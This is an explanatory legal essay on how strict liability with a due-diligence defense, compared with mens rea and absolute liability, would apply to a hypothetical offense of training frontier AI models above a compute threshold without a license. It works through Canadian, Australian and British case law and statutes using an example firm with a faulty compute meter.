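# Strict liability with a due-diligence defense for crimes of unlicensed frontier AI training

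## Training without a license: the offense and the fault it could require

Under strict liability with a due-diligence defense, the prosecution must prove that the defendant did a prohibited act, but not what the defendant knew or intended. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care to prevent the offense. Canadian courts apply this rule to most regulatory offenses, which set standards for otherwise lawful activities such as driving, fishing and waste disposal. Some legislators and researchers want governments to license the training of the largest AI models. A licensing law with criminal penalties would need a rule about fault, and this rule is one candidate.

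### Licenses, compute and thresholds

A license is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. A licensing offense is the crime of doing it without that permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. An excellent driver who never took the driving test commits the offense even on an empty road, because the offense protects the system of checks, and the danger those checks are meant to prevent may be absent in a particular case.

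*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for this kind of licensing. A developer would need a regulator's approval before training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or offering access to it. The paper's precedents are American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from early research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. A license to train looks most like a reactor construction permit, since both are required before the dangerous thing exists.

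Such a law must also define which training requires a license. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training above a threshold, usually 10^26 FLOP, would require a license. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, while 50,000 such chips would take a little over three weeks.

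*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives several reasons for using training compute to define frontier models. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute, inspectors can measure and verify the amount, and developers can estimate it before a training run begins. Being able to estimate it in advance probably matters most for a criminal offense. A legislature could instead forbid the unlicensed training of models with dangerous abilities, which would track the risk more closely, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, when the developer would already have committed the offense.

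California's legislature had a related worry when it passed Senate Bill 53, its 2025 transparency law for AI developers. The law, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. When it does, the department must consider whether people can tell before they start training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

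Compute is still a crude measure of danger. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the figure of 10^26. No model on the market had reached it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions.

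A firm may build a dangerous model just under the threshold or a harmless one above it, so crossing the threshold is little evidence of how blameworthy a firm is. If the firm is to blame, it is mostly for how it behaved toward the licensing rule itself.

Senate Bill 53 also supplies a workable definition of a frontier developer. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person, which in legal usage includes a company, who has trained or started to train such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. Annual revenue above $500 million makes a company a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties,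 but the basic definition has no size requirement, so it also covers a startup with ten employees and enough rented chips. Because the definition includes intended use, a company that plans a run above the threshold is covered from the first day, while one that exceeds the threshold without planning to is covered only once its total does so.

### Three fault rules and one suspended driver

Suppose the police stop a driver for a broken tail light and find that the authorities suspended her license a month ago over an unpaid fine. She never received the notice and didn't know about the suspension. Whether she is guilty depends on which of three fault rules applies to the offense. Justice Dickson set them out in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the pollution case that established the middle rule, strict liability with a due-diligence defense. Canadian legislatures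 have at one time or another applied each of them to driving while suspended.

For a mens rea offense, the prosecution must prove a blameworthy state of mind as well as the act. Canada's federal Criminal Code treats driving while suspended this way. In one Nova Scotia appeal, the only issue was whether a certificate from the motor vehicle registry was enough by itself to prove that the driver knew of the suspension. Recklessness can take the place of knowledge, and so can wilful blindness, as when a driver leaves an official envelope sealed because she suspects what is in it. Carelessness is not enough, so a driver who would have known of the suspension had she kept her address up to date is innocent.

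Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove the defendant's state of mind. It can convict a driver of driving while suspended by proving that she drove and that her license was suspended, unless she proves that she took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made her driving lawful. In *R. v. Perras (C.)* (2014), a justice of the peace accepted that a driver did not know of a suspension for unpaid fines but convicted anyway. The Saskatchewan Court of Queen's Bench allowed the driver's appeal because the offense was one of strict liability and the justice had in effect treated it as one of absolute liability.

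But ignorance alone does not satisfy the rule. In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), a driver had let his license lapse while he waited for a renewal notice. He mistook the license's expiry date for the date a fee was due, and did nothing to check. The Supreme Court of Canada entered a conviction on the ground that the lower courts had confused passivity with diligence.

Absolute liability removes even this defense. In 1982 British Columbia amended its Motor Vehicle Act so that proof of driving established guilt whether or not the driver knew of the suspension. The driver with the lost notice would be guilty under that law however careful she had been. The offense also carried imprisonment, and in *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985) the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with imprisonment was unconstitutional.

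The rules also differ in who must persuade the court, and to what standard. The prosecution must always prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt. Under a mens rea offense it must also prove the guilty mind to that standard, so a driver who honestly believed that her license was good needs only to leave the court in reasonable doubt about her knowledge, even if her belief was unreasonable. Under strict liability she must prove that she was careful or that her mistake was reasonable, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). If the evidence is evenly balanced, the court must therefore acquit her under the mens rea rule but convict her under strict liability.

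English and American lawyers often say "strict liability" where a Canadian would say "absolute liability". In 1986 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of a pharmacist who had supplied drugs on a forged prescription, although it accepted that the pharmacist was blameless. English lawyers call that strict liability. Canadian usage was also inconsistent before 1978. An Ontario judge whom the Supreme Court of Canada quoted in *Sault Ste. Marie* wrote of "strict liability (sometimes referred to as absolute liability)". Below, "strict liability" has its modern Canadian meaning, which allows the defendant a defense of reasonable care.

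### A model offense and an example firm

A hypothetical statute can carry the same three rules over to AI. It has two clauses:

1. Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a license.
2. It is a defense for the defendant to prove that it took all reasonable care to avoid committing the offense.

The second clause makes this a strict liability offense. Without it, the offense would require mens rea if the drafters added "knowingly" to the first clause, or impose absolute liability if they provided that guilt follows from the act alone. No such offense is in force in the United States or the European Union as of early December 2026. The California, New York and Illinois statutes in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI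 Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a federal permit scheme with prison terms of up to 20 years, but the scheme is still a bill.

Suppose a firm without a license uses 9.0 x 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the text in a very large collection. The firm then uses another 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes 0.9 x 10^25 FLOP and adjusting the weights takes 0.6 x 10^25.

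| Work done | FLOP | Running total with generation | Running total without generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 x 10^25 | 9.0 x 10^25 | 9.0 x 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating text | 0.9 x 10^25 | 9.9 x 10^25 | 9.0 x 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.6 x 10^25 | 1.05 x 10^26 | 9.6 x 10^25 |

The firm is 5% over the threshold if the count includes the computing used to generate text during reinforcement learning, but 4% under, and has done nothing unlawful, if that computing is excluded. An engineer could wrongly include or exclude it in good faith. Generating this text takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer, which nobody calls training, but here the text is generated only to train the model.

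If the hypothetical statute counts it, the firm crosses the line about two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. This assumes that the two kinds of work, which alternate in practice, do so in steady proportion. The same chips keep running the same program, so nothing visible marks the point at which the training becomes an offense.

Finally, suppose the firm's managers believed throughout that the total would be 9.6 x 10^25, because their metering software recorded the updates but did not record the generation.

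Under absolute liability, the firm is guilty if the prosecution proves that its training used a total of 1.05 x 10^26 operations and that it had no license. The faulty meter is not a defense, though it may reduce the firm's sentence.

If the offense requires mens rea, the firm would probably be acquitted. The prosecution would have to prove that the firm's directing mind (the senior people whose knowledge the law treats as the company's own) knew the total was above the threshold, saw a real risk that it was and carried on, or deliberately avoided finding out. Managers who honestly trusted a bad meter did none of these things, even if trusting it was careless. But if the meter worked and the managers misread the statute as excluding generation, they made a mistake of law, which courts rarely excuse under any of the three rules.

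Under strict liability the prosecution proves the same two facts as under absolute liability, and the firm then has to prove that it took due care. In *Sault Ste. Marie*, the Supreme Court of Canada required an employer whose staff had done the prohibited act to show that it had a proper system to prevent the offense and had taken reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. Here the firm would need a method of counting operations that was fit to cover reinforcement learning, and some check that it actually did. The managers' sincerity would not be enough. By their own figures, the run they had planned came within 4% of a criminal threshold, and a court would want to know why nobody had asked which operations the count left out.

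## Canada's middle category: R. v. Sault Ste. Marie

In November 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal and Construction to get rid of its garbage. The contract required Cherokee to find a site and supply the labor, material and equipment. Cherokee chose land beside Cannon Creek, which runs into the Root River. Springs on the site flowed into the creek, so Cherokee buried them under fill and piled garbage on top, compacting it in layers and covering each day's load with sand or gravel. The mound eventually sloped steeply to within twenty feet of the creek and polluted the water.

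An Ontario statute made it an offense to discharge polluting material into a watercourse, or to cause or permit someone else to. A first conviction carried a fine of up to $5,000. A later one carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court convicted Cherokee, and prosecutors also charged the city over pollution between March and September 1972.

Four courts ruled on that charge before it reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The trial judge acquitted the city because Cherokee was an independent contractor and the city had taken no part in the dumping. A second judge retried the case and convicted the city, holding that the offense did not require mens rea, or a guilty mind. The Divisional Court quashed the conviction, mainly because it thought the charge combined several offenses, and added that the prosecution should have proved mens rea. The Ontario Court of Appeal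 agreed that mens rea was required. Two of its three judges found too little evidence of it and ordered a new trial, while the third thought the city had clearly known of the danger to the water and failed to use its power to stop it.

In May 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order for a new trial, but for a different reason. The city had offered no evidence that it had been careful, and the trial judge had not considered whether care would be a defense. Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, thought it unfair to judge the city's fault on findings the lower courts had made for other purposes.

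### The arguments about absolute liability

Dickson began with two conflicting moral concerns. People whom a dangerous business might poison or injure have a strong claim to protection, but most people also recoil from punishing someone who did nothing wrong. Courts had usually assumed they had to choose between requiring full mens rea, which does too little to protect potential victims, and imposing absolute liability, which allows blameless defendants to be punished.

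One argument for absolute liability is that people will take more care if they know that no excuse will be accepted. In 1967, a New Zealand judge, Mr Justice Wilson, refused to excuse a disqualified driver who had honestly miscalculated when his ban ended. According to the newspaper report *Judge Rules On Driving While Disqualified*, he reasoned that disqualified drivers would take extra care to avoid mistakes once they realized that mistakes were no defense.

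Dickson answered that there was no evidence of this effect. He asked why someone who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that no amount of care would be a defense. He also suspected that convicting careful people would breed cynicism about the law.

Dickson's answer is incomplete because a careful defendant can always stay further from the legal limit. Under absolute liability, the example firm might have planned a smaller run to leave room for errors it could not foresee. The firm would give up some lawful training by doing so, but this is still an effect on behavior, and he did not discuss it.

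The other main argument is that regulatory cases are numerous and mostly petty, and if prosecutors had to prove each defendant's state of mind, nearly every violator would escape and the courts would clog. Dickson replied that courts already hear evidence of care at sentencing, so they could also hear it when deciding guilt. Alberta and Manitoba had traffic statutes that let a judge dismiss a charge if the driver had not been negligent.

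Defenders of absolute liability added that the fines are small and the convictions carry little stigma. Dickson pointed out that a defendant still loses time and some reputation, and pays legal costs. Fines had also grown from $20 or $25 to thousands of dollars, and the statute before him allowed prison for a second conviction.

He was most persuaded by an objection of principle. Serious crimes also harm the public, yet the prosecution must prove mens rea for them, so the public interest cannot by itself justify convicting people who are not at fault.

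### Why the defendant proves its care

Dickson did not want to require mens rea either, because he thought wrongful intention virtually impossible to prove in most regulatory cases. He had a precedent in *R. v. Pierce Fisheries*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few years earlier. Pierce Fisheries had more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises, including some lobsters below the legal size. The majority held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the company knew about the undersized lobsters. It repeated an Ontario court's warning that a regulatory statute would become "a legislative sieve" if defendants could escape by denying any evil intent.

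Dickson gave a narrow reading to *Pierce Fisheries*, which had looked like a ruling for absolute liability. The majority in that case had remarked that employees were packing the lobsters by hand, so a responsible employee could easily have found the undersized ones. He thought this left room for a defense if a company had done everything possible to find out whether it had any. Lobster cases now depend on that question. In *R. v. Croft* (2003), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal heard an appeal by a man fined $5,000 for undersized lobsters and treated the charge as one of strict liability with a due-diligence defense.

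Dickson required the defendant to prove that it took due care, because the defendant is usually the only one with the means of proof. When a creek is polluted, for example, only the company knows what inspections it ordered and what its managers did with the results. He thought this especially true of "a large and complex corporation". The reasoning also fits an AI developer well, since the records of a training run are stored on computers that the developer owns or rents.

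He also argued that the burden was not unfair, because the alternative was absolute liability, under which the defendant has no defense. This is the weaker half of his reasoning, because there were other alternatives. He described one himself, from *R. v. Industrial Tankers* (1968), where an Ontario judge applying the same pollution section had required the prosecution to prove that the defendant could have prevented the pollution and did not. A legislature could also give the defendant only an evidential burden, which means the defendant must point to some evidence of care and the prosecution must then disprove it. Strict liability is less harsh on defendants than absolute liability but harsher than either of these alternatives. Defendants later challenged the burden under Canada's constitution.

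### An unlicensed driver in Adelaide and a farmhouse near Oxford

Dickson credited the Australian courts with leading the way, particularly the High Court of Australia in *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941). Annie Proudman had let a man named Hawke, who had no current license, drive a car on a South Australian road. The statute punished anyone who "permits" an unlicensed person to drive. A single judge set aside her conviction because she had believed on reasonable grounds that Hawke was licensed. The state's full court restored it, and she asked the High Court for leave to appeal.

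Justice Dixon (a different judge from Canada's Dickson) accepted that the prosecution did not have to prove she knew Hawke was unlicensed. But he thought she would generally have an excuse if she honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would have made her act innocent. He wrote that the presumption in favor of this excuse was weak for health and safety offenses but still applied.

Proudman lost anyway. Justice Rich concluded that "if she did not know she did not inquire", and inferred that she did not care. Dixon doubted whether she had thought about Hawke's license at all, and if she had not, she had no belief about it that could be reasonable.

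*Proudman* supports the Canadian rule less strongly than its reputation suggests. The defendant had no reasonable belief, so the court did not need to decide whether such a belief would have excused her. Justice McTiernan thought it would not. Dixon also left open who should lose if the evidence about the belief was evenly balanced. He wrote that the burden was "in the first place" on the defendant, but might not stay there in the end.

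English judges took up the idea in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford, let out the rooms and visited occasionally to collect rent and letters. The police found cannabis there. Magistrates fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking it, although everyone accepted that she had not known. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that the statute covered only managers who knew of that use or shared in it.

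Lord Pearce observed that no landlady could protect herself from such a charge by being careful: "The most that vigilance can attain is advance knowledge of their own guilt." He would have liked English courts to adopt a "sensible half-way house" in which defendants prove their innocence on the balance of probabilities, but *Woolmington v. Director of Public Prosecutions* held him back. In that 1935 decision, the House of Lords ruled that the prosecution must prove guilt and the accused need only raise a doubt. Lord Reid also regretted that courts so often seemed to have to choose between full mens rea and an absolute offense, and suggested shifting the burden of proof or requiring gross negligence.

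Lord Diplock saw no conflict with *Woolmington*, because he would have placed a lighter burden on the defendant. In his view, once there was some evidence of a reasonable mistake, the jury should acquit unless it was sure there had been none. Dickson quoted Diplock's account of *Woolmington* with approval but adopted the heavier burden that Pearce had described. He wrote that *Woolmington* concerned true crimes, and he found it ironic that lawyers used a case about protecting the accused to deny careful defendants any defense.

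Dickson went beyond the Australian rule by putting the final burden of proof on the defendant. Dixon had left open who bore it, and Diplock had put it on the prosecution. Dickson also answered the objection that such a change should be left to legislatures, replying that judges had invented absolute liability for these offenses in the nineteenth century and had been developing the defense too.

### The three categories and the two forms of the defense

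The judgment sorts offenses as follows:

1. **Mens rea offenses.** True crimes belong here, and the prosecution can prove the state of mind by inference from the act or by additional evidence. A regulatory offense belongs here only if the statute contains a word such as "wilfully", "knowingly" or "intentionally".
2. **Strict liability offenses.** Regulatory offenses belong here by default.
3. **Absolute liability offenses.** An offense belongs here only if the legislature has made clear that guilt follows from the act alone.

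A court decides whether a legislature has made that clear mainly by looking at the overall pattern of the regulation, its subject matter, the importance of the penalty and the precision of the language.

A defendant can establish reasonable care by proving either that it made a reasonable mistake of fact or that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the particular event. Dickson explained that courts had previously discussed only mistakes because most of the earlier cases concerned status, such as whether a driver had a license. In those cases, a defendant is careless by failing to find out the facts. A factory owner who knows a tank holds acid has made no mistake of fact when the tank leaks, so the defense depends on how well the owner looked after the tank.

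A firm charged with unlicensed training could raise either form of the defense. The example firm would argue mistake, because its training would have been lawful if the faulty meter's figure had been correct. Another firm might count correctly and program the run to stop at 9.9 x 10^25, but the stop might fail overnight. If its engineers didn't know until morning, the firm could argue that it had taken all reasonable steps. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and later rulings give more detail on how much care is enough.

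A company's defense depends on whether its directing mind exercised due diligence. Dickson took this rule from *Tesco v. Nattrass*, an English case on a statutory version of the defense.

### Control and contractors

Before the city needed a defense, the prosecution had to prove that the city had done the prohibited act, even though Cherokee's workers had dumped the garbage. Under Dickson's factual test, a defendant is responsible for pollution if it "can and should control the activity" at the stage where the pollution happens. A defendant may "cause" pollution by actively undertaking the work, or "permit" it by passively failing to prevent what it ought to have foreseen.

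The contract is relevant but not decisive. If it gives the defendant a right to intervene, and doing so would have prevented the pollution, the defendant is normally liable for failing to intervene. If it gives no such right, the court looks at the rest of the circumstances. Dickson contrasted a homeowner, who is probably not responsible if a local firm paid to collect the garbage dumps it in a river, with a large corporation that hands industrial pollutants to a small contractor with no experience of them. A city has even less excuse and "cannot slough off responsibility by contracting out the work", since it can supervise its contractors through by-laws as well as contracts.

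The test also limits liability for other people's acts. Dickson quoted the English judge Devlin, who had warned that punishing people for the acts of those they could not reasonably influence amounts to "pouncing on the most convenient victim".

Suppose an AI developer pays a smaller company to do the reinforcement learning on its model, and that work takes the total training compute over the threshold. If the developer sets the length of the run and can halt it, the reasoning in *Sault Ste. Marie* suggests that the developer is liable as well as the contractor. A cloud company that rents out the chips is a harder case, because it can cut off the power but may not know what its customer is computing or how much the customer has already done elsewhere.

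Who is liable would depend largely on the statute's verb. The Ontario statute covered anyone who discharged, caused or permitted pollution, and Dickson built his test around those words. The model offense covers only those who "train". A court might read that to include a developer who directs a contractor, but probably not a cloud company that fails to intervene. Adding "cause or permit" would cover both more reliably.

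### How a Canadian court would classify the model offense

If the model offense had no due-diligence clause and simply prohibited training above the threshold without a license, a Canadian court would have to decide how to classify the offense.

A Canadian court would probably treat unlicensed frontier AI training as a strict liability offense, because the offense belongs to a licensing scheme that regulates an otherwise lawful activity to protect the public. Canadian courts still apply Dickson's presumption to such statutes. Mondaq's *Officer and Director Liability for Environmental Offences Confirmed on Appeal* describes a 2026 case in which a Mr. Mossman argued that he should not be liable for environmental offenses merely because of his role in a company. The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal, holding that such offenses are presumed to be strict liability and require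 mens rea only if the statute expressly says so.

A prosecutor who wanted absolute liability could compare the compute threshold to a speed limit. Both are exact numbers, and precise language is one of the four considerations. In *R. v. Hickey* (1976), a driver proved that his speedometer was faulty and that he had honestly relied on it. Ontario's Divisional Court accepted the defense, but the Court of Appeal restored the conviction because it held that speeding was an absolute offense. The driver was in a similar position to the example firm with its faulty meter.

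Unlicensed training differs from speeding on the other considerations. Speeding cases are numerous and the fines are usually small, so the argument from cost has some force there. Very few firms can train above 10^26 FLOP, each prosecution would be a major case, and the penalties would presumably be large. The rest of the statute could still be decisive. If the legislature included a due-diligence defense in its reporting offenses but not in the training offense, a court might conclude that the omission was deliberate.

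If the drafters added "knowingly" to make this a mens rea offense, they would also have to specify what the defendant must know. Proudman had argued that nobody can "permit" something without knowing of it. Dixon answered that she had to know she was permitting a man to drive a motor vehicle on a road, but not that he lacked a license. A court could similarly read "knowingly train" to require knowledge of the training, but not of the total compute or the missing license. Adding the word would then change almost nothing about what prosecutors must prove, since anyone training a frontier model knows they are doing so.

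A prison term makes absolute liability much less likely, and the constitution has barred combining the two since the 1985 British Columbia reference. But a prison term does not automatically turn a regulatory offense into a mens rea offense. The Ontario pollution statute allowed a year in prison, and Dickson still classified the offense as one of strict liability. He also quoted the American scholar Sayre, who in 1933 accepted shifting the burden of proof even for offenses with a substantial prison term, as long as the defendant was allowed to prove an honest and reasonable mistake.

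A maximum sentence of 20 years, as in the American permit bill, would be much harder to fit into this category. Dickson was writing about offenses that he considered "in substance of a civil nature", such as traffic infractions and the sale of impure food. He also reasoned that the pollution offense was not a true crime because a province has no power to create one. Canada's Parliament does have that power. If it attached a 20-year sentence to unlicensed training without mentioning fault, a court would probably treat the offense as a true crime and require the prosecution to prove mens rea.

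## Defenses written into statutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Unlike Dickson in Canada, English judges have not created a defense of reasonable care. If a British statute creates an offense without mentioning fault, an English judge can either presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind, as the House of Lords did in Stephanie Sweet's case, or convict however careful the defendant was, as happened to the pharmacist with the forged prescription. The judge cannot add a defense of reasonable care because the common law (the law that judges make) contains none, as explained in *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and proposes reforms. An English defendant can therefore rely on having been careful only if Parliament wrote that defense into the statute, and the wording determines who can use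 it and what they must prove.

### The standard formula

Section 24 of the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, a consumer protection statute, contains a typical due-diligence defense. The defendant must prove that the offense resulted from a mistake, reliance on information supplied to it, another person's "act or default", an accident, or some other cause beyond its control. It must also prove that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid an offense by itself or by anyone under its control.

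The two phrases overlap, but they roughly separate setting up a system from making sure people follow it. Viscount Dilhorne, a judge in *Tesco v. Nattrass*, said that to establish the defense, a company had to check that its system was operating and that the person in charge was doing the job, as well as devising a good system and choosing a competent person to run it. Dickson later required much the same of Canadian employers.

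A defendant who blames someone else, or information that someone else supplied, must normally give the prosecutor written notice at least seven clear days before the hearing. The notice must include whatever the defendant knows about that person's identity. If the example firm had bought its faulty meter from a software vendor, it would have to name the vendor. The rule gives the prosecutor time to check the claim and perhaps to charge the other person instead.

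Under section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990, a food company must still prove that it took precautions and exercised diligence, but it no longer has to prove that the offense had one of the listed causes. The company may therefore lose because of a failing that made no difference. The Food Law Group, an association of food lawyers, gave the example of a manufacturer that never inspects its production line. If a saboteur puts a foreign body in the food, the manufacturer might be unable to use the defense even if it proves that no inspection would have caught the saboteur.

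The same section makes the defense easier to prove for a business that neither prepared nor imported the food. A shop selling another company's branded product can prove it by showing that someone outside the shop's control caused the offense, that the shop made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on its supplier's checks, and that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

A similar case could arise in AI licensing. Suppose a developer publishes a model and reports that training took 9.5 x 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 9.9 x 10^25. A second firm then fine-tunes the model with another 0.2 x 10^25. The total appears to be 9.7 x 10^25 but is really 1.01 x 10^26. If the statute counts the original training, as California's definition does, the second firm has crossed the 10^26 threshold because of compute it had no way to measure. A provision modeled on the food rule could specify which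 checks would be enough for such a firm.

Both statutes are still in force, but Parliament has replaced most of the offenses to which section 24 applied. The consumer law that has governed unfair trading since April 6, 2025 repeats the defense almost word for word and applies it to offenses that carry up to two years in prison. The defense does not cover traders who knowingly or recklessly fall short of professional standards, presumably because the prosecution must already prove fault in those cases.

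### Who can use the defense in the embryology statute

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 is a closer model for AI because it criminalizes doing certain scientific work without a license from a specialist regulator. Section 3 prohibits creating a human embryo outside the body without a license, and section 41 sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for doing so. The maximum is ten years for some acts that no license can authorize, such as keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days.

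Section 41(11) provides a due-diligence defense to any offense under the Act. Defendants must prove both that they took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, and that at the time they were covered by a license, by a written agreement with a license holder, or by directions from the regulator. A license covers the "person responsible" who supervises the work, anyone designated in the license or in a notice to the regulator, and anyone acting under their direction.

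An unlicensed person therefore cannot use the due-diligence defense. Staff at a clinic licensed to store embryos can argue that they were careful if a mix-up leads them to do something the license does not permit. But a scientist who runs a laboratory on a forged license that an intermediary sold her cannot use the defense, however thoroughly she checked the document, because no license applied to her.

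Section 41(10) gives a narrower defense to some unlicensed people: those who acted under someone else's direction and reasonably believed both that the other person was licensed and that the license covered the work. The scientist's technician could use this defense, but the scientist could not because nobody was directing her.

This is reasonable for embryos because people do not create them in a laboratory by accident, and anyone who runs such a laboratory knows that the work needs a license. But a company can cross a compute threshold by accident, as the example firm did. If drafters copied section 41(11) into an AI statute, a licensed developer that exceeded the limit in its license could plead that it had been careful, but the example firm could not. The defense would therefore be unavailable for the main offense, training without a license.

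Restricting the defense to license holders would still give a firm planning a run at 96% of the threshold a reason to apply for a license it might not need, and the regulator would learn about the run in advance. But the legislature could get the same information by requiring firms to report runs near the threshold, which is more direct and less harsh than taking away a careful firm's only defense. The model offense's second clause avoids the problem by giving the defense to "the defendant", licensed or not. Drafters might still borrow section 41(10) for employees and contractors who reasonably believed that the developer had a license.

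The embryology statute also shows the limits of a named supervisor's criminal liability. Prosecutors charged one clinic's supervisor, known as the "person responsible", with keeping an embryo without a license because an embryologist had broken the rules without the supervisor's knowledge. The trial judge found no case to answer. McNab (2004), in *Chief Executive's letter*, told clinics that the Court of Appeal had agreed: supervisors are guilty if they keep the embryo themselves or take part in someone else's keeping it, but their appointment alone does not make them the keeper. The regulator's remedy against a negligent supervisor is to revoke the license. If an AI statute required each developer to name a responsible executive, a British court would probably interpret "train" the same way, unless the offense explicitly covered the executive.

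### Washing powder in Northwich

The House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v Nattrass* (1972) is the leading case on how a company proves its own diligence. In September 1969, a Tesco store in Northwich displayed a notice offering a giant packet of Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d. instead of 3s. 11d. The store had run out of the reduced packets, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, John Clement. Clement was supposed to make sure that special offers were available as advertised, but he did not notice the problem and recorded in his daily return that all the offers were in order. A customer paid the full price and complained.

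According to the law report in uniset.ca's *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1972), an official named Nattrass then charged Tesco with offering goods at a price lower than the actual one. In January 1970, Tesco served notice on both Nattrass and Clement that it would rely on section 24 and blame Clement.

The magistrates accepted that Tesco had a proper system, in which it instructed its managers and had several levels of supervisors check on them. They still convicted Tesco, because they thought that a company's own manager could not be "another person". An appeal court disagreed with that reasoning but upheld the conviction because it thought Tesco had delegated its duty of care to Clement, so his carelessness was Tesco's.

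The House of Lords acquitted the company in March 1971. A company acts only through people, so the judges had to decide whose care or carelessness counted as the company's own. They limited the group to the directors and other senior officers who control the company, along with anyone to whom the board has delegated part of that control. Clement ran one of hundreds of stores and had to follow instructions from above, so his failure was the default of another person. Tesco's own diligence depended on how its senior people had set up and supervised the system. The judges also thought that Parliament had meant to spare employers who had done everything they reasonably could. If every employee's carelessness counted against the employer, large employers would almost never succeed with the defense.

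Politicians objected to the decision at once. According to Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained on May 10, 1971 that nobody had expected a large company to escape liability by blaming one of its managers. The minister, Nicholas Ridley, refused to amend the Act and said that the decision had not significantly weakened it.

Fletcher-Cooke's complaint leaves out that Tesco also had to prove it had real supervision in place. Prosecutors might also have been able to charge Clement, because another section of the 1968 Act let them charge the person whose act or default had caused the offense. Section 20 of the Food Safety Act 1990 has the same rule. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* the court read "default" to mean a failure to carry out a legal duty. But the complaint had some force, because the ruling favors big companies. A mistake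 in a store is less likely to count as the company's own when there are more layers of management between the store and the board. The Law Commission later warned that the rule gives companies a perverse incentive to keep their directors from knowing about such mistakes.

Under this ruling, the engineer who configured an AI developer's compute meter would be "another person". The developer would still have to prove that its senior people had set up a way of checking the meter and made sure the checks were done.

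### Senior managers since 2023

British courts also used the directing-mind test for offenses that require mens rea, but Parliament has replaced much of it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable when a senior manager committed an economic crime, such as fraud, while acting within their authority. The change took effect on December 26, 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, extends the rule to every kind of crime.

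Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in managing the organization's activities or in deciding how to manage them. That should include the head of training at most AI developers, even one who isn't on the board. If Britain made unlicensed training a mens rea offense, prosecutors could convict the company by proving that the head of training knew the run was over the threshold.

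Section 250 has a less obvious effect on strict liability offenses. It makes a company answer for a crime that its senior manager has committed, but it does not directly change whose care the court examines when the company pleads its own diligence. *Tesco* still governs that question, though the new rule may offer prosecutors a way around it. If the AI statute copies the rule in section 20 of the food statute, a head of training who carelessly approves the faulty meter is personally guilty, because the offense is due to her default. She is a senior manager, so section 250 makes the company guilty as well, and Brightmine notes that having reasonable procedures is no defense to a charge under that section. The company might then be convicted even if its board supervised her carefully. Clement was probably too junior for this argument to have worked against Tesco. A British AI statute that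 includes a due-diligence defense ought to specify whether the defense survives section 250.

### Failure to prevent

Parliament took a third approach to company liability in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company commits an offense if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. The company has a defense if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, and the government must publish guidance on those procedures. A similar offense has applied to fraud since September 1, 2025, but only for large organizations, which are those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. They have a defense if they prove that they had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

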